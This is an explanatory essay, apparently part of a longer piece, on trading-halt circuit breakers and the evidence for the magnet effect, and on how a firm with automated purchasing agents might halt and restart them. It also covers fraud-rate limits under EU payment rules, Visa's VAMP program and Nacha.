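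Some respondents told ESMA that standard halts suit bonds badly because bond prices are set largely outside trading venues, so large price jumps on a venue are often harmless. ESMA then allowed venues without an order book or regular auctions to use any other arrangement that halts or constrains trading. It also dropped a plan to make venues publish how often their halts were triggered, after respondents warned that detailed figures could help manipulators. Regulators would instead receive qualitative information about the halts.

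The draft would replace the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which was still in force in September 2026. In late 2025 the Commission postponed many related standards until after October 2027, but not the one on circuit breakers, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFIR and MiFID II review*. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the rules on running trading venues from a directive, which each country writes into its own law, to a regulation that applies directly. The Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) records that some member states supported the move while others worried about legal uncertainty and cost.

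### Restarting with a few trial orders

An exchange can reopen on a timer because the auction finds a new price. Calder needs a different rule because its agents may still be faulty. It also can't wait for the average over its latest 20,000 orders to recover, because that average stays at £51 while buying is blocked. The past hour's spending does fall during a block. Once it is below the £100,000 cap, the payment service accepts orders again and an agent stuck in a loop resumes. The agent could then spend £100,000 every hour, or £2.4 million a day. So once the cap has blocked an order, the block should stay in place until somebody lifts it.

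Software engineers use a pattern, also called a circuit breaker, that tests the system before a full restart. Michael Nygard popularised it in the book *Release It!* (2007). It controls requests from one program to another and has three states, named as in an electrical circuit:

- *Closed*: requests pass as usual, and the breaker opens if too many fail.
- *Open*: the breaker refuses every request.
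- *Half-open*: after a set time, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

A few trials are enough to detect an obvious failure, such as a request that gets no answer. But Calder's order values vary so much that a 5% overcharge would be very hard to detect from the average of a few dozen ordinary orders.

Calder can get around this by choosing trial orders for goods with known list prices. Suppose honest prices for these goods typically differ from the list by £2. The average difference over 50 orders then has a standard error of £2/√50, or £0.28, which is as precise as the average of 20,000 ordinary orders. If the trial orders are for things that clients need anyway, the test wastes nothing.

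The limit for passing this trial should be stricter than the limit for halting. Calder halts when prices average £1 above normal. The table shows how often a repair would pass the 50-order trial with a restart limit of £1 or £0.50.

| State of the repair | Passes with a £1 limit | Passes with a 50p limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fault gone | Almost always | 96% |
| Overcharge cut from 5% to 2.5% | 19% | 0.4% |
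| No improvement | Almost never | Almost never |

The stricter limit sends 4% of good repairs back for a second trial, which might take an hour and cost £250. If Calder restarted with a 2.5% overcharge, the £51 breaker would take another 19 hours to trip, and the fault would cost another £20,000. The halt limit has to be loose because a halt interrupts normal buying, but the trial limit can be stricter because normal buying has already stopped.

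The right number of trial orders depends on the fault. Fifty orders would be too few to detect a doubled rate of bad orders, because Calder would expect 0.2 bad orders normally and 0.4 with the fault. With 5,000 orders, it would expect 20 normally and 40 with the fault. If it restarted fully only when fewer than 30 were bad, it would do so after 98% of good repairs and 4% of useless ones. Placing those orders at a quarter of normal speed would take a day, and they would take another two days to arrive. Fraud rates take weeks to appear, so they need a different kind of restart rule.

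Calder also has to remove the overpriced orders from the breaker's window. After the price fault, the window holds 12,000 good orders followed by 8,000 overpriced ones. As repaired agents resume, their orders replace the old good ones first, so the average would otherwise stay close to £51 for the next 12,000 orders and could trip the breaker again at any moment.

Sometimes the halt will have an innocent cause, such as suppliers raising their prices. Once an outside source confirms the increase, Calder should adopt the new price as its baseline, as Limit Up-Limit Down does after an auction.

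### Restarting purchases without ordering twice

If deliveries take two days, about 40,000 orders worth £2 million are on their way when a halt begins. Agents that count only the stock on the shelves when they restart would order many of those goods again. Calder's stock records therefore have to include goods in transit.

Requests that build up during the halt can also cause duplicate orders. If a building runs out of printer paper and its system asks for more every hour, a ten-hour halt produces ten requests for one delivery. Calder can prevent this by giving each need one reference number, made up of the building, the item and the date it ran out. The payment service refuses a second order with the same reference. If each attempt had a new number, the ten requests would look like ten separate needs.

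Even without duplicates, a ten-hour halt leaves a backlog of about 8,300 requests worth £417,000 in total. If the agents placed them all at once, they would hit the £100,000 hourly cap and stop again. Normal buying uses about £42,000 an hour, which leaves £58,000 for the backlog, so clearing it would take about seven hours. The most urgent requests should go first, and clients can withdraw any they no longer need.

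Some goods can't wait for the restart, such as parts for a boiler in winter or batteries for fire alarms. If these make up 2% of orders, or about 17 an hour, one person could approve them by hand during the halt. Even if every one were 5% too expensive, the overcharge would be only £1,000 a day. Calder should write the list of essential goods in advance and keep it where the agents can't change it, because a faulty agent might label everything essential.

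Bills also keep falling due during a halt. If Calder stopped paying its suppliers, some might suspend its account, and it would be unable to buy from them even after the agents were working again. It can keep paying for goods that have arrived and withhold only the amounts it disputes. If a supplier billed £52.50 for an order that should have cost £50, Calder would pay £50 and query the remaining £2.50.

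Two people should have to approve the restart: a purchasing manager who understands the repair, and a risk manager whose performance doesn't depend on how much Calder buys. Both need deputies for nights and weekends. Without them, a halt could last all weekend, which would cost £15,750 (63 hours at £250 an hour). Everyone also has to follow the same procedure. While preparing for their 2019 test, US exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a Level 3 halt. They have since agreed to open as they would on any other day.

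Calder's checklist for restarting after the price fault might look like this:

1. An engineer identifies the cause and shows, using recorded orders, that the repair removes it.
2. The operations team confirms that every agent is running the repaired version.
3. The payments team checks every order that got no answer against the supplier's records.
4. The purchasing team adds goods in transit to the stock records and removes duplicate and outdated requests from the backlog.
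5. The risk manager takes the overpriced orders out of the breaker's window and checks that nobody has changed the baseline or the thresholds.
6. The agents place 50 trial orders. The average overpayment is below 50p, and each order appears exactly once in the supplier's records.
7. The purchasing manager and the risk manager both approve the restart.
8. The agents run at a quarter of normal speed for two hours, while the risk manager compares their prices with list prices. Either manager can stop them again without the other's agreement.
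9. The agents return to normal speed, and the payment service releases the backlog within the hourly cap.

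## Whether trading halts help or make things worse

US stock exchanges have had automatic market-wide halts since 1988, and economists still disagree about whether they help. A halt can give buyers time to arrive, but traders who expect one may sell early and push prices down faster.

### How a pause can bring in buyers

The main argument for halts comes from Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*. Their models concern the two basic ways to trade. A market order trades at once at whatever price is available, while a limit order trades only at a stated price or better. With neither one can a trader take account of everything that other traders are doing at that moment. In a crash, this can keep buyers away:

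1. Many investors try to sell at once, and a share falls quickly from $100 to $90.
2. Some investors with cash think $90 is cheap. But if they send a market order, the price could be $94 by the time it trades. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, define this "transactional risk" as the risk that a market order trades at an unfavourable price. A limit order at $90 avoids overpaying, but if the price keeps falling, the buyer ends up with a share worth less than $90.
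3. Some of these buyers wait, so the price falls further and becomes even harder to predict.
4. A halt breaks the cycle by giving buyers time to see how many shares are for sale, and at what price, before the reopening auction.

A halt works if the price fell because buyers were scarce. If it fell because the company announced a large loss, a halt only delays the move to the new price. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study by ESMA economists, makes this distinction and notes that halts are thought to be less effective against price changes caused by real news. A breaker that measures only the price can't distinguish the two cases.

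Theoretical results on trading halts depend on what a model assumes about information. Kodres's review of the research, *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, reports that in most models any stoppage is worse than unimpeded trading, but that halts look better in models where some traders know more than others.

### How the prospect of a pause can cause selling

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made the opposite argument in 1994. In his model, as summarised by Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, some traders have to trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Without a halt, they spread their orders over time, but as the price nears a halt, they bring their orders forward to avoid getting stuck.

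The prospect of a trading halt can make the halt more likely, because traders sell early to avoid being stuck. This is called the *magnet effect*. Suppose a fund has to sell 100,000 shares, and every 1,000 shares in a batch lower the price of the whole batch by one cent. Selling everything at once would cost the fund $100,000, while selling two batches of 50,000 an hour apart would cost $50,000. But suppose a halt might prevent the second sale, and each unsold share would then cost the fund $2. If the chance of a halt is 50%, the cheapest plan is to sell about 67,000 shares immediately. If it is 90%, the cheapest plan is to sell about 91,000. These early sales push the price closer to the limit that triggers a halt, which gives other funds a reason to sell early too.

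In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the effect arises even though nobody has a deadline. Investors can't adjust their holdings to news during a halt, so holding shares becomes riskier. As the market nears the limit, some investors sell, and the price has to fall far enough for others to buy. This pressure and the price swings grow as the limit gets closer. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can leave investors worse off overall if they trade mainly to share risk, which it prevents, or better off if they trade mainly to speculate irrationally.

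Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model a crash as a run, in which investors sell because they expect others to sell. They find that a halt can contain such a run, but that badly set thresholds can start one.

Keeping the limit secret or halting at random would make it harder for traders to exit before a halt. But Guillaumie and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a halt, such as how long it will last, can also discourage the buyers the halt is meant to attract. Only about half of the EU trading venues they checked disclosed their thresholds.

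### The US halts of March 2020

As Covid-19 spread, the US market-wide halt triggered four times in eight trading days. This table shows how the S&P 500 moved on each day, compared with the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
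| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group, which consisted of exchanges and FINRA with advisers from large trading and investment firms, compared the days with halts to January 2020 and to other volatile days that spring. Before the halts, quoted prices moved unusually sharply from second to second. Soon after trading reopened, they moved about as much as on the other volatile days. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as a normal opening auction in January, so the halts had not driven buyers and sellers away. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

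The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, reached a similar conclusion in May 2022. Its *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. It also compares companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with similar companies just outside it, and finds no significant difference. The halt stopped trading in both groups, so this comparison can show whether being in the index mattered, but not whether the halt helped.

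Another problem with comparing the market before and after a halt is that halts begin when prices are moving unusually fast, and unusual conditions tend to fade anyway. If volatility in one ten-minute period had a correlation of 0.6 with volatility in the next, a period three standard deviations above normal would be followed, on average, by one 1.8 standard deviations above normal, even without a halt. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, when trading is usually most volatile.

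One way round this is a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* applies this design to the March halts and finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. Trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, which fits Greenwald and Stein's argument that a pause brings in buyers. The rise in volatility seems to contradict the working group, but both could be right if there was a short burst of uncertainty before the market settled. The comparison group is a weak point of any such study, because no US shares trade normally during a market-wide halt.

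There are also only four halts to study, all from one crisis. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the limit in March 2020. He suggests in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. No one can check this or the working group's view that the halts helped.

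### China, January 2016

After Chinese shares fell by 45% between June and August 2015, regulators introduced a market-wide halt on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later.

| Event | 4 January | 7 January |
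|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halted | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumed | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closed | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January investors could trade for only about 13 minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after the market had lost more than 10% in four trading days. The index rose 2% the next day.

Many people blamed the two limits for being too close together. After the first halt, the index had to fall only two more percentage points to close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. Something similar had happened in the US in October 1997. The first halt came with the Dow down 4.5%, and the second closed the market 24 minutes after trading resumed, with the Dow down about 7%. According to the MWCB Working Group, people believed afterwards that the closeness of the limits and the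 threat of closure may have added to the selling.

Setting the limits close together also makes a closure more likely even if nobody rushes to trade before it. If the US rules in March 2020 had closed the market after a 9% fall, two percentage points beyond the first limit, trading would have ended early on three of the four days with halts. One of these was 18 March, when the index recovered to finish only 5.2% down.

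A rough calculation helps separate the two explanations for China. Jian and colleagues found that while the rule was in force, CSI 300 futures prices had a standard deviation of 0.18% a minute before each day's first halt. If the index had kept moving at random at that rate after reopening, its chance of falling another two percentage points before the normal close would have been about 23% on 4 January and 43% on 7 January. A closure was therefore quite likely just because the limits were so close together. But the chance of falling that far within six minutes, let alone one, would have been almost zero. Something else must explain the speed, such as a rush to sell before the closure, or sell orders that built up during the 15-minute halt.

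News may also have played a part. China's central bank set a lower value for the yuan on the morning of 7 January, and a ban on share sales by large investors was due to expire the next day. These events cast doubt on Jian and colleagues' claim that there were no major economic shocks or announcements in those four days.

Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect by comparing the days when the rule applied with the last ten trading days of 2015. As the index neared the 5% limit, ordinary volatility did not rise significantly, and futures prices were no more likely to fall in the next minute. Close to the limit, they fell in only about half of the minutes. But jumps became more common. There were 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes before the rule took effect and ten in 624 minutes while it applied, and the average jump grew from 0.08% to 0.21%. Each percentage point that the index moved towards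 the limit raised the chance of a jump by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6%. In an earlier period, the index fell just as far without the rule, and its distance from the equivalent limit had no significant effect.

This is some of the most direct evidence for a magnet effect, but it isn't strong. The statistical model used 15 variables to explain ten jumps, which makes its estimates unreliable. The result was also significant for only two of the three index futures tested.

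Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, examined how China's trading halts affected A shares, which trade in yuan, and B shares, which trade in foreign currency. They found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices take longer to adjust to new information.

### Halts in single shares

Halts in individual shares are far more common than market-wide ones, so researchers have more data on them. Guillaumie and colleagues identified 8,896 halts on EU trading venues between April and December 2016, and kept the 4,250 that they could measure properly. The table shows how conditions changed on average for the halted shares. The *spread* is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and a wider spread makes trading more expensive.

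| Period compared before and after the halt | Change in volatility | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | +0.39 basis points (not significant) | +3.44 basis points |
| 5 minutes | −0.36 basis points | +1.84 basis points |
| 10 minutes | −1.70 basis points | +0.79 basis points |

Prices became steadier over ten minutes but not over two, while trading became more expensive, especially at first. Volatility may have fallen partly because extreme conditions usually fade anyway. To get clean measurements, the study also left out halts that came within ten minutes of another halt in the same share. That probably removed many of the cases in which the first halt had failed to calm trading.

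A separate analysis covered runs of consecutive halts on 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the EU, when 1,250 halts affected 429 shares. After a run of halts, volatility was 24 basis points lower than before the first one, and spreads were 60 basis points narrower. The halts may have helped more under severe stress. But traders were learning more about the referendum's effects as the day went on, so spreads would probably have narrowed even without the halts.

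Guillaumie and colleagues also measured how much of the price adjustment took place in the auction that ended each halt. They used the price change before the halt to predict the change over the whole period, up to ten minutes after trading resumed, and then checked how much of the unpredicted part was already in the auction price. About a third was, compared with only 12% for scheduled midday auctions. The halt auctions therefore helped the market find a price, but most of the adjustment came after normal trading resumed.

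On the London Stock Exchange, the auction after a trading halt ends at a random moment within a 30-second period, so a few extra seconds of halt have nothing to do with market conditions. Brugler and Linton used this randomness to study halts in July and August 2011. When a share was falling, a longer auction made trading in it worse afterwards, with more erratic prices for a given amount of trading. When a share was rising, the auction's length made no clear difference. This is good evidence about the effect of a few extra seconds, but it doesn't show whether a halt is better than no halt.

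Brugler and Linton studied how halting one large UK company's shares affected the shares of others, by comparing halts with near misses, in which a share almost reached its limit. When a share was falling, a halt improved trading in others from the same industry. One possible reason is that falling prices force traders who have borrowed money to sell other shares, and a halt interrupts this selling. When a share was rising, a halt made prices elsewhere more erratic. So halts in falling shares may protect the wider market even if they do little for the shares themselves.

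US evidence shows that trouble can also spread the other way. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* studied single-share halts and found that the price moves that triggered them came with surges in volume, spreads and volatility that gradually faded. It also considered whether traders who bet on related shares moving together pass the disruption on to shares that haven't halted.

### Tests of the magnet effect

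Analyses of the March 2020 halts have reached opposite conclusions about the magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group found no evidence for it. The S&P 500 kept falling after each halt, to between 8% and 12% below the previous close, and the group took this to mean that the 7% limit did not attract prices. But the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt, so prices afterwards are weak evidence about it. On 11 March the index turned back after falling 6.07%, short of the limit, but this is only one case.

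Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges looked at trading just before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive orders rather than rush to place them. Kodres looked at the same events and concluded that the magnet effect was at work, because prices fell a long way and the falls sped up towards the limit. Most of these halts were poor tests of the effect. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, which left no time for anyone to rush. On 9 and 12 March, futures had already fallen by their 5% overnight limit, so shares were bound to open sharply lower. 18 March was the only date on which the market approached the limit gradually during the day.

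Because halts are rare, Chen and colleagues studied every approach to the limit, including those that didn't end in a halt. They used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest limit. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose fastest close to the limit, as their model predicts. However, before the first halt of the day, the distance to the limit is 7% minus the day's fall so far. Large falls make markets volatile with or without a circuit breaker, so it is hard to tell whether the falls or the circuit breaker caused these effects.

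Results from other countries are mixed. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a study of Taiwan that found prices accelerated strongly towards upper limits but only weakly towards lower ones. A study of India found the reverse. Both countries used limits on single shares, under which trading continues inside a fixed range, so the results may not apply to market-wide halts.

One of the better comparisons comes from the US, where regulators introduced single-share halts in stages after the 2010 flash crash. This let Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak compare shares that had the halts with shares that did not yet. They found no magnet effect, according to Guillaumie and colleagues. Extreme price moves became rarer and less severe, apparently because well-informed traders held back some orders to avoid causing a halt.

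The evidence makes a magnet effect more plausible when a limit is close to normal price moves and reaching it closes the market for the day, as in China. The evidence for the effect is weak when limits are wider and halts are short. Chen, as reported by Vereckey, advises setting wider limits in more volatile markets. He also suggests looking for direct signs that trading has broken down, because a price fall alone may only reflect bad news.

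### What carries over to a firm's own breaker

An exchange halts trading to help buyers and sellers find a price, whereas Calder halts its agents to limit its loss. Calder would therefore benefit from stopping the 5% overcharge even if every supplier's prices were more volatile the next day.

The magnet effect also depends on people who know that a halt is near and gain by acting first. Calder's agents order what buildings need and have no reason to rush, as long as nobody tells them how much of the £100,000 hourly cap is left. But clients who learned that the cap was nearly full might send in next week's requests early, and buying would stop sooner. Calder can discourage this by filling requests in order of urgency instead of order of arrival.

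For the same reason, Calder can safely set two limits close together, such as its alert at £80,000 and its block at £100,000. The gap matters only because it determines how long staff have to respond. An agent stuck in a loop spending £500 a second would go from the alert to the block in 40 seconds, so Calder couldn't rely on the alert to stop that fault.

A timed pause is less useful to a firm than to an exchange. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which a stream of mistaken orders lasts for a fixed period. The halt prevents large price swings simply by letting part of that period pass while nobody can place orders. Waiting would not repair Calder's faulty agents, so the firm's restart depends on a repair and a trial.

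A trading firm that stops trading faces a risk that Calder doesn't, because the shares it already holds can still change in price. If it holds $100 million of shares that typically move 2% in a day, a full day's halt would expose it to a typical gain or loss of $2 million. The same risk makes investors sell early in the model by Chen and colleagues. When its breaker trips, the firm should therefore block orders that add to its positions but have a separate, tested system for orders that reduce them, without relying on the faulty system to identify them.

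Halting one part of a business can also move the problem elsewhere. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a stock's main exchange halted, trading in it largely stopped on other venues that were still open. At Calder, activity elsewhere would rise instead, because agents that can't use a blocked supplier will look for another. Suppose the blocked supplier and a competitor each normally get 5% of orders. If all the blocked supplier's orders went to that competitor, its share would double to 10%, which would trip the breaker on supplier shares and halt more buying. When Calder blocks a supplier, it should decide where those orders will go and adjust the expected shares to match.

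The March 2020 halts also show why every route needs an automatic stop. CME, the main US futures exchange, learned of each halt on a conference call, and staff stopped trading by hand about a minute later. According to the MWCB Working Group, about 4,400 futures and options contracts traded during these delays. Options exchanges, which stop when they receive the halt message, still had to cancel about 5,000 trades sent after the halts began.

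Calder can also get better evidence than an exchange can. Its recorded orders show what each fault was costing before the halt, so it can estimate how much the halt saved. When a signal is weak and it isn't clear whether to slow the agents or block them, Calder could choose at random. After a few dozen cases, it could compare the average cost of each response, including the cost of late deliveries.

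## Acting on fraud rates that are known only weeks later

Calder learns that an item was wrong about two days after ordering it, but fraud takes much longer to discover. If an agent pays a fake seller, staff may notice only when they chase a missing delivery or check a monthly card statement. Calder disputes the payment with its bank only after that, so it can't know a day's fraud rate on the day itself. UK customers have up to 13 months to report a payment they didn't authorise. The FCA's *Notes on completing REP017 Payments Fraud Report* (2021) therefore tell payment firms to correct figures they have already submitted when late reports come in, or when an investigation finds that a suspicious payment was genuine.

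### Estimating the final rate from early disputes

Suppose 0.2% of Calder's payments normally end in a dispute, or 40 of each day's 20,000, and 30% of disputes arrive within 14 days. The payments from one day two weeks ago have produced 24 disputes so far, a rate of 0.12%. That looks lower than normal. But if those 24 are only 30% of the eventual total, there will be about 80, and the final rate will be

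0.12% / 0.30 = 0.4%

or twice the normal rate. The table applies the same correction to payments of four ages. The last column gives a 95% range that allows for chance variation in the number of disputes.

| Age of the day's payments | Share of disputes normally in by then | Disputes so far | Uncorrected rate | Corrected rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 90% | 36 | 0.18% | 0.20% | 0.14–0.28% |
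| 30 days | 60% | 26 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 0.14–0.32% |
| 14 days | 30% | 24 | 0.12% | 0.40% | 0.26–0.60% |
| 7 days | 10% | 8 | 0.04% | 0.40% | 0.17–0.79% |

Fraud appears to be falling in the uncorrected rates because newer payments have had less time to attract disputes. The corrected rates show that it has probably doubled. Estimates for the newest payments are the least certain, but Calder can narrow the range by combining days. The two most recent days together have 32 disputes, which again gives a rate of 0.40%, with a range of 0.27% to 0.56%.

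The 30% is also an estimate. If the true share were between 25% and 35%, the 14-day estimate could be between 0.34% and 0.48% even without chance variation. Allowing for both kinds of error widens the range to about 0.2% to 0.7%. Combining more days reduces the chance variation but not an error in the 30%.

That share can change suddenly. If Calder's bank added a button for disputing payments in its app, 60% of disputes might arrive within 14 days instead of 30%. The same 24 disputes would then imply a final rate of 0.2%, which is normal. A new kind of fraud that takes longer to notice would instead make the estimate too low. Calder can look for such changes by checking how long recent disputes took to arrive, but a change that has just begun will be hard to see.

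A breaker can act before the final rate is known by comparing the number of disputes on payments that are 14 days old with the 12 that Calder normally sees at that age. If disputes are independent, halting at 24 or more would cause a false halt about once every two years. This comparison depends on disputes arriving at their usual speed.

Even a good early estimate comes after two weeks of losses. If the dispute rate doubled, Calder would make 40 extra fraudulent payments a day, worth £2,000 in total. It would lose £28,000 before the first of these payments were 14 days old, compared with £120,000 if it waited 60 days for nearly all the disputes.

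### The EU exemption from strong customer authentication

EU law uses a late fraud rate to decide when payment firms can skip a security check. *Strong customer authentication* means confirming a payer's identity with at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something the payer has, such as a phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a firm skip this check on a remote payment, such as an online purchase, if three conditions hold:

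- The firm's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate.
- The payment is within the size limit for that reference rate.
- A real-time analysis finds no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location.

| Largest payment, EU | Largest payment, UK | Reference rate for cards | Reference rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | £85 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
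| €250 | £220 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | £440 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. It includes payments that the firm authenticated, and it counts stolen money even if the firm later recovers it. If a firm handles €1 billion of remote card payments in 90 days and €500,000 of that is fraudulent, its rate is 0.05%, so it can use the exemption for payments up to €250.

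If fraud then rises to €700,000, the rate is 0.07%, which is above the 0.06% limit. The firm must immediately report this to its regulator and describe how it plans to bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the firm must immediately stop using the exemption for payments between €100 and €250. It can still exempt payments up to €100, where the limit is 0.13%. The firm can resume exempting the larger payments after one quarter at or below 0.06%, but it must first notify the regulator and provide evidence.

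Late reports weaken this rule because the formula doesn't correct for them. If fraud reports arrived at the pace in Calder's table, a firm would know about only two thirds of the fraud from the past 90 days. A firm with a true rate of 0.09% would measure 0.059% and pass. A yearly audit of the method and the reported rates might reveal the problem, but only long after the quarter ended.

The EU rule's restart condition is also weak, because it uses the same limit that stopped the exemption, while Calder tests repaired agents against a stricter limit than the one that halted them. The rate may also fall just because the firm is authenticating more payments. A firm whose rate is 0.07% with the exemption and 0.05% without it could resume after one good quarter, exceed the limit for two more quarters and stop again. It could keep skipping authentication for two quarters in every three without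 fixing anything. In the UK, firms that want to resume report their latest rate, the underlying data and the calculation method on the FCA's breach form, *Notification that the fraud rate exceeds the reference fraud rate* (2021). The form doesn't require them to show that the rate will stay low once they resume.

After Brexit, the FCA (2020) revoked the EU regulation for the UK and issued its own standards. It kept the same reference rates and conditions for losing and regaining the exemption, but set the payment sizes in pounds.

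Both sets of rules are due to change. The Council of the EU adopted a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026. A few days later, the European Parliament had yet to hold its second reading, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The new rules will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that they strengthen requirements to monitor payments and make firms that fail to do so more likely to owe refunds. In the UK, the government found that strong authentication had reduced fraud but burdened customers. The government has committed to revoking the legal requirement for it so that the FCA can write more flexible rules, according to A&O Shearman's *UK modernising payment services regulation*.

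### Visa's limits on merchants and their banks

Card networks set their own limits on fraud. An *acquirer* is the bank or payment company that handles card payments for a merchant. The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, or VAMP, covers payments made without presenting a card, which are mostly online, and uses this ratio each month:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

Visa's ratio counts transactions, whereas the EU rate adds up their value. A fraudulent payment of €5,000 therefore counts as much as a hundred fraudulent payments of €50 in the EU rate, but only as much as one of them in Visa's ratio. A sale can also count twice in the numerator of Visa's ratio if the cardholder's bank reports it as fraud and the cardholder disputes it.

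These are Visa's limits for most regions. A basis point is one hundredth of one per cent, so 150 basis points is 1.5%.

| What Visa measures | Limit | Minimum monthly count |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 50 basis points | 1,500 fraud reports and disputes |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 70 basis points | 1,500 fraud reports and disputes |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 150 basis points | 1,500 fraud reports and disputes |
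| Card-number guessing | 2,000 basis points of payment attempts | 300,000 guessing attempts |

On 1 April 2026 Visa cut the merchant limit from 220 to 150 basis points (2.2% to 1.5%) in Asia-Pacific, Canada, Europe and the US. The limit in Latin America and the Caribbean was already 150. The limit stayed at 220 in Visa's region for Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with a minimum of 150 reports and disputes worth at least $75,000. A shop with 100,000 sales and 1,800 reports and disputes in a month has a ratio of 1.8%, so it would have passed in most regions in March but not in April.

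The merchant limit applies only when the acquirer is within its own limits, but an acquirer close to breaching its limits has reason to be stricter with merchants. If a fifth of its sales came from merchants with a ratio of 1.5% and the rest from merchants with a ratio of 0.25%, its overall ratio would reach the 0.5% limit. The acquirer might then drop a merchant that was still within Visa's merchant limit.

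Dividing a month's disputes by the same month's sales also misstates the dispute rate when sales change. Suppose 0.9% of a toy shop's sales lead to a dispute, always a month later. The shop makes 200,000 sales in December and 80,000 in January. January's 1,800 disputes come from December's sales, but dividing them by January's sales gives 2.25%, well over the limit. For a merchant whose sales double every month, with the same delay, the calculation gives only half the true rate. Matching each dispute to the month of the sale would fix both errors, but the result would come later or need the correction above.

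Visa leaves disputes out of a merchant's ratio if the merchant settles them through Visa's approved services before it collects the data. This encourages quick refunds, but it also lets a merchant lower its ratio without reducing fraud, by refunding everyone who complains.

### Why a ratio needs a minimum count

A merchant with two disputes in a month of 100 sales has a ratio of 2%, above Visa's limit. But with so few disputes, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7% (the 95% confidence interval). If the true rate were an acceptable 0.5%, the merchant would still have two or more disputes in about 9% of months, and a 68% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in a year.

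With 1,500 disputes in 100,000 sales, chance matters much less. If disputes are independent, the 95% range around the 1.5% ratio is about 1.42% to 1.58%.

Much smaller minimums would remove most of the errors caused by chance. A merchant with 667 sales a month and a true rate of 0.5% would have ten or more disputes in a month about once in 35 years. But an acquirer or card network that watched 100,000 such merchants would wrongly flag about 240 of them every month. A high minimum also limits how many cases staff have to review.

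But the minimum lets small merchants have very high rates without breaching the limit. A merchant with 5,000 sales and 1,000 disputes has a ratio of 20% but falls short of the 1,500 minimum. Its disputes still count towards its acquirer's ratio, so the acquirer has a reason to act. The EU rule has no minimum. At a small payment firm with €1 million of remote card payments a quarter, a single fraud of €150 would produce a rate of 0.015%, above the 0.01% limit for the largest payments. Requiring two consecutive quarters above the limit gives such firms some protection.

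Calder could use a lower minimum for its own suppliers. It might investigate any supplier with at least ten disputes and three times the normal rate, and review smaller groups together.

### Nacha's limits on returned payments

Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the US network for payments between bank accounts. It limits the rate at which customers' banks return *debits* (payments that a business pulls from a customer's account). The rate covers the previous 60 days or two calendar months.

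| Type of return | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer did not authorise the debit | 0.5% | The business's bank must bring the rate down |
| Wrong or closed account | 3% | Nacha may open an inquiry |
| All returns | 15% | Nacha may open an inquiry |

Consumers' banks generally have 60 days to return an unauthorised debit, but a debit to a closed or non-existent account usually comes back within two banking days. A fraudster who guesses account numbers will therefore cause a jump in the rate of closed or non-existent account returns within days, long before the rate of unauthorised returns reflects the full damage. An outdated customer list can cause the same jump, so Nacha has good reason to start with an inquiry instead of a penalty.

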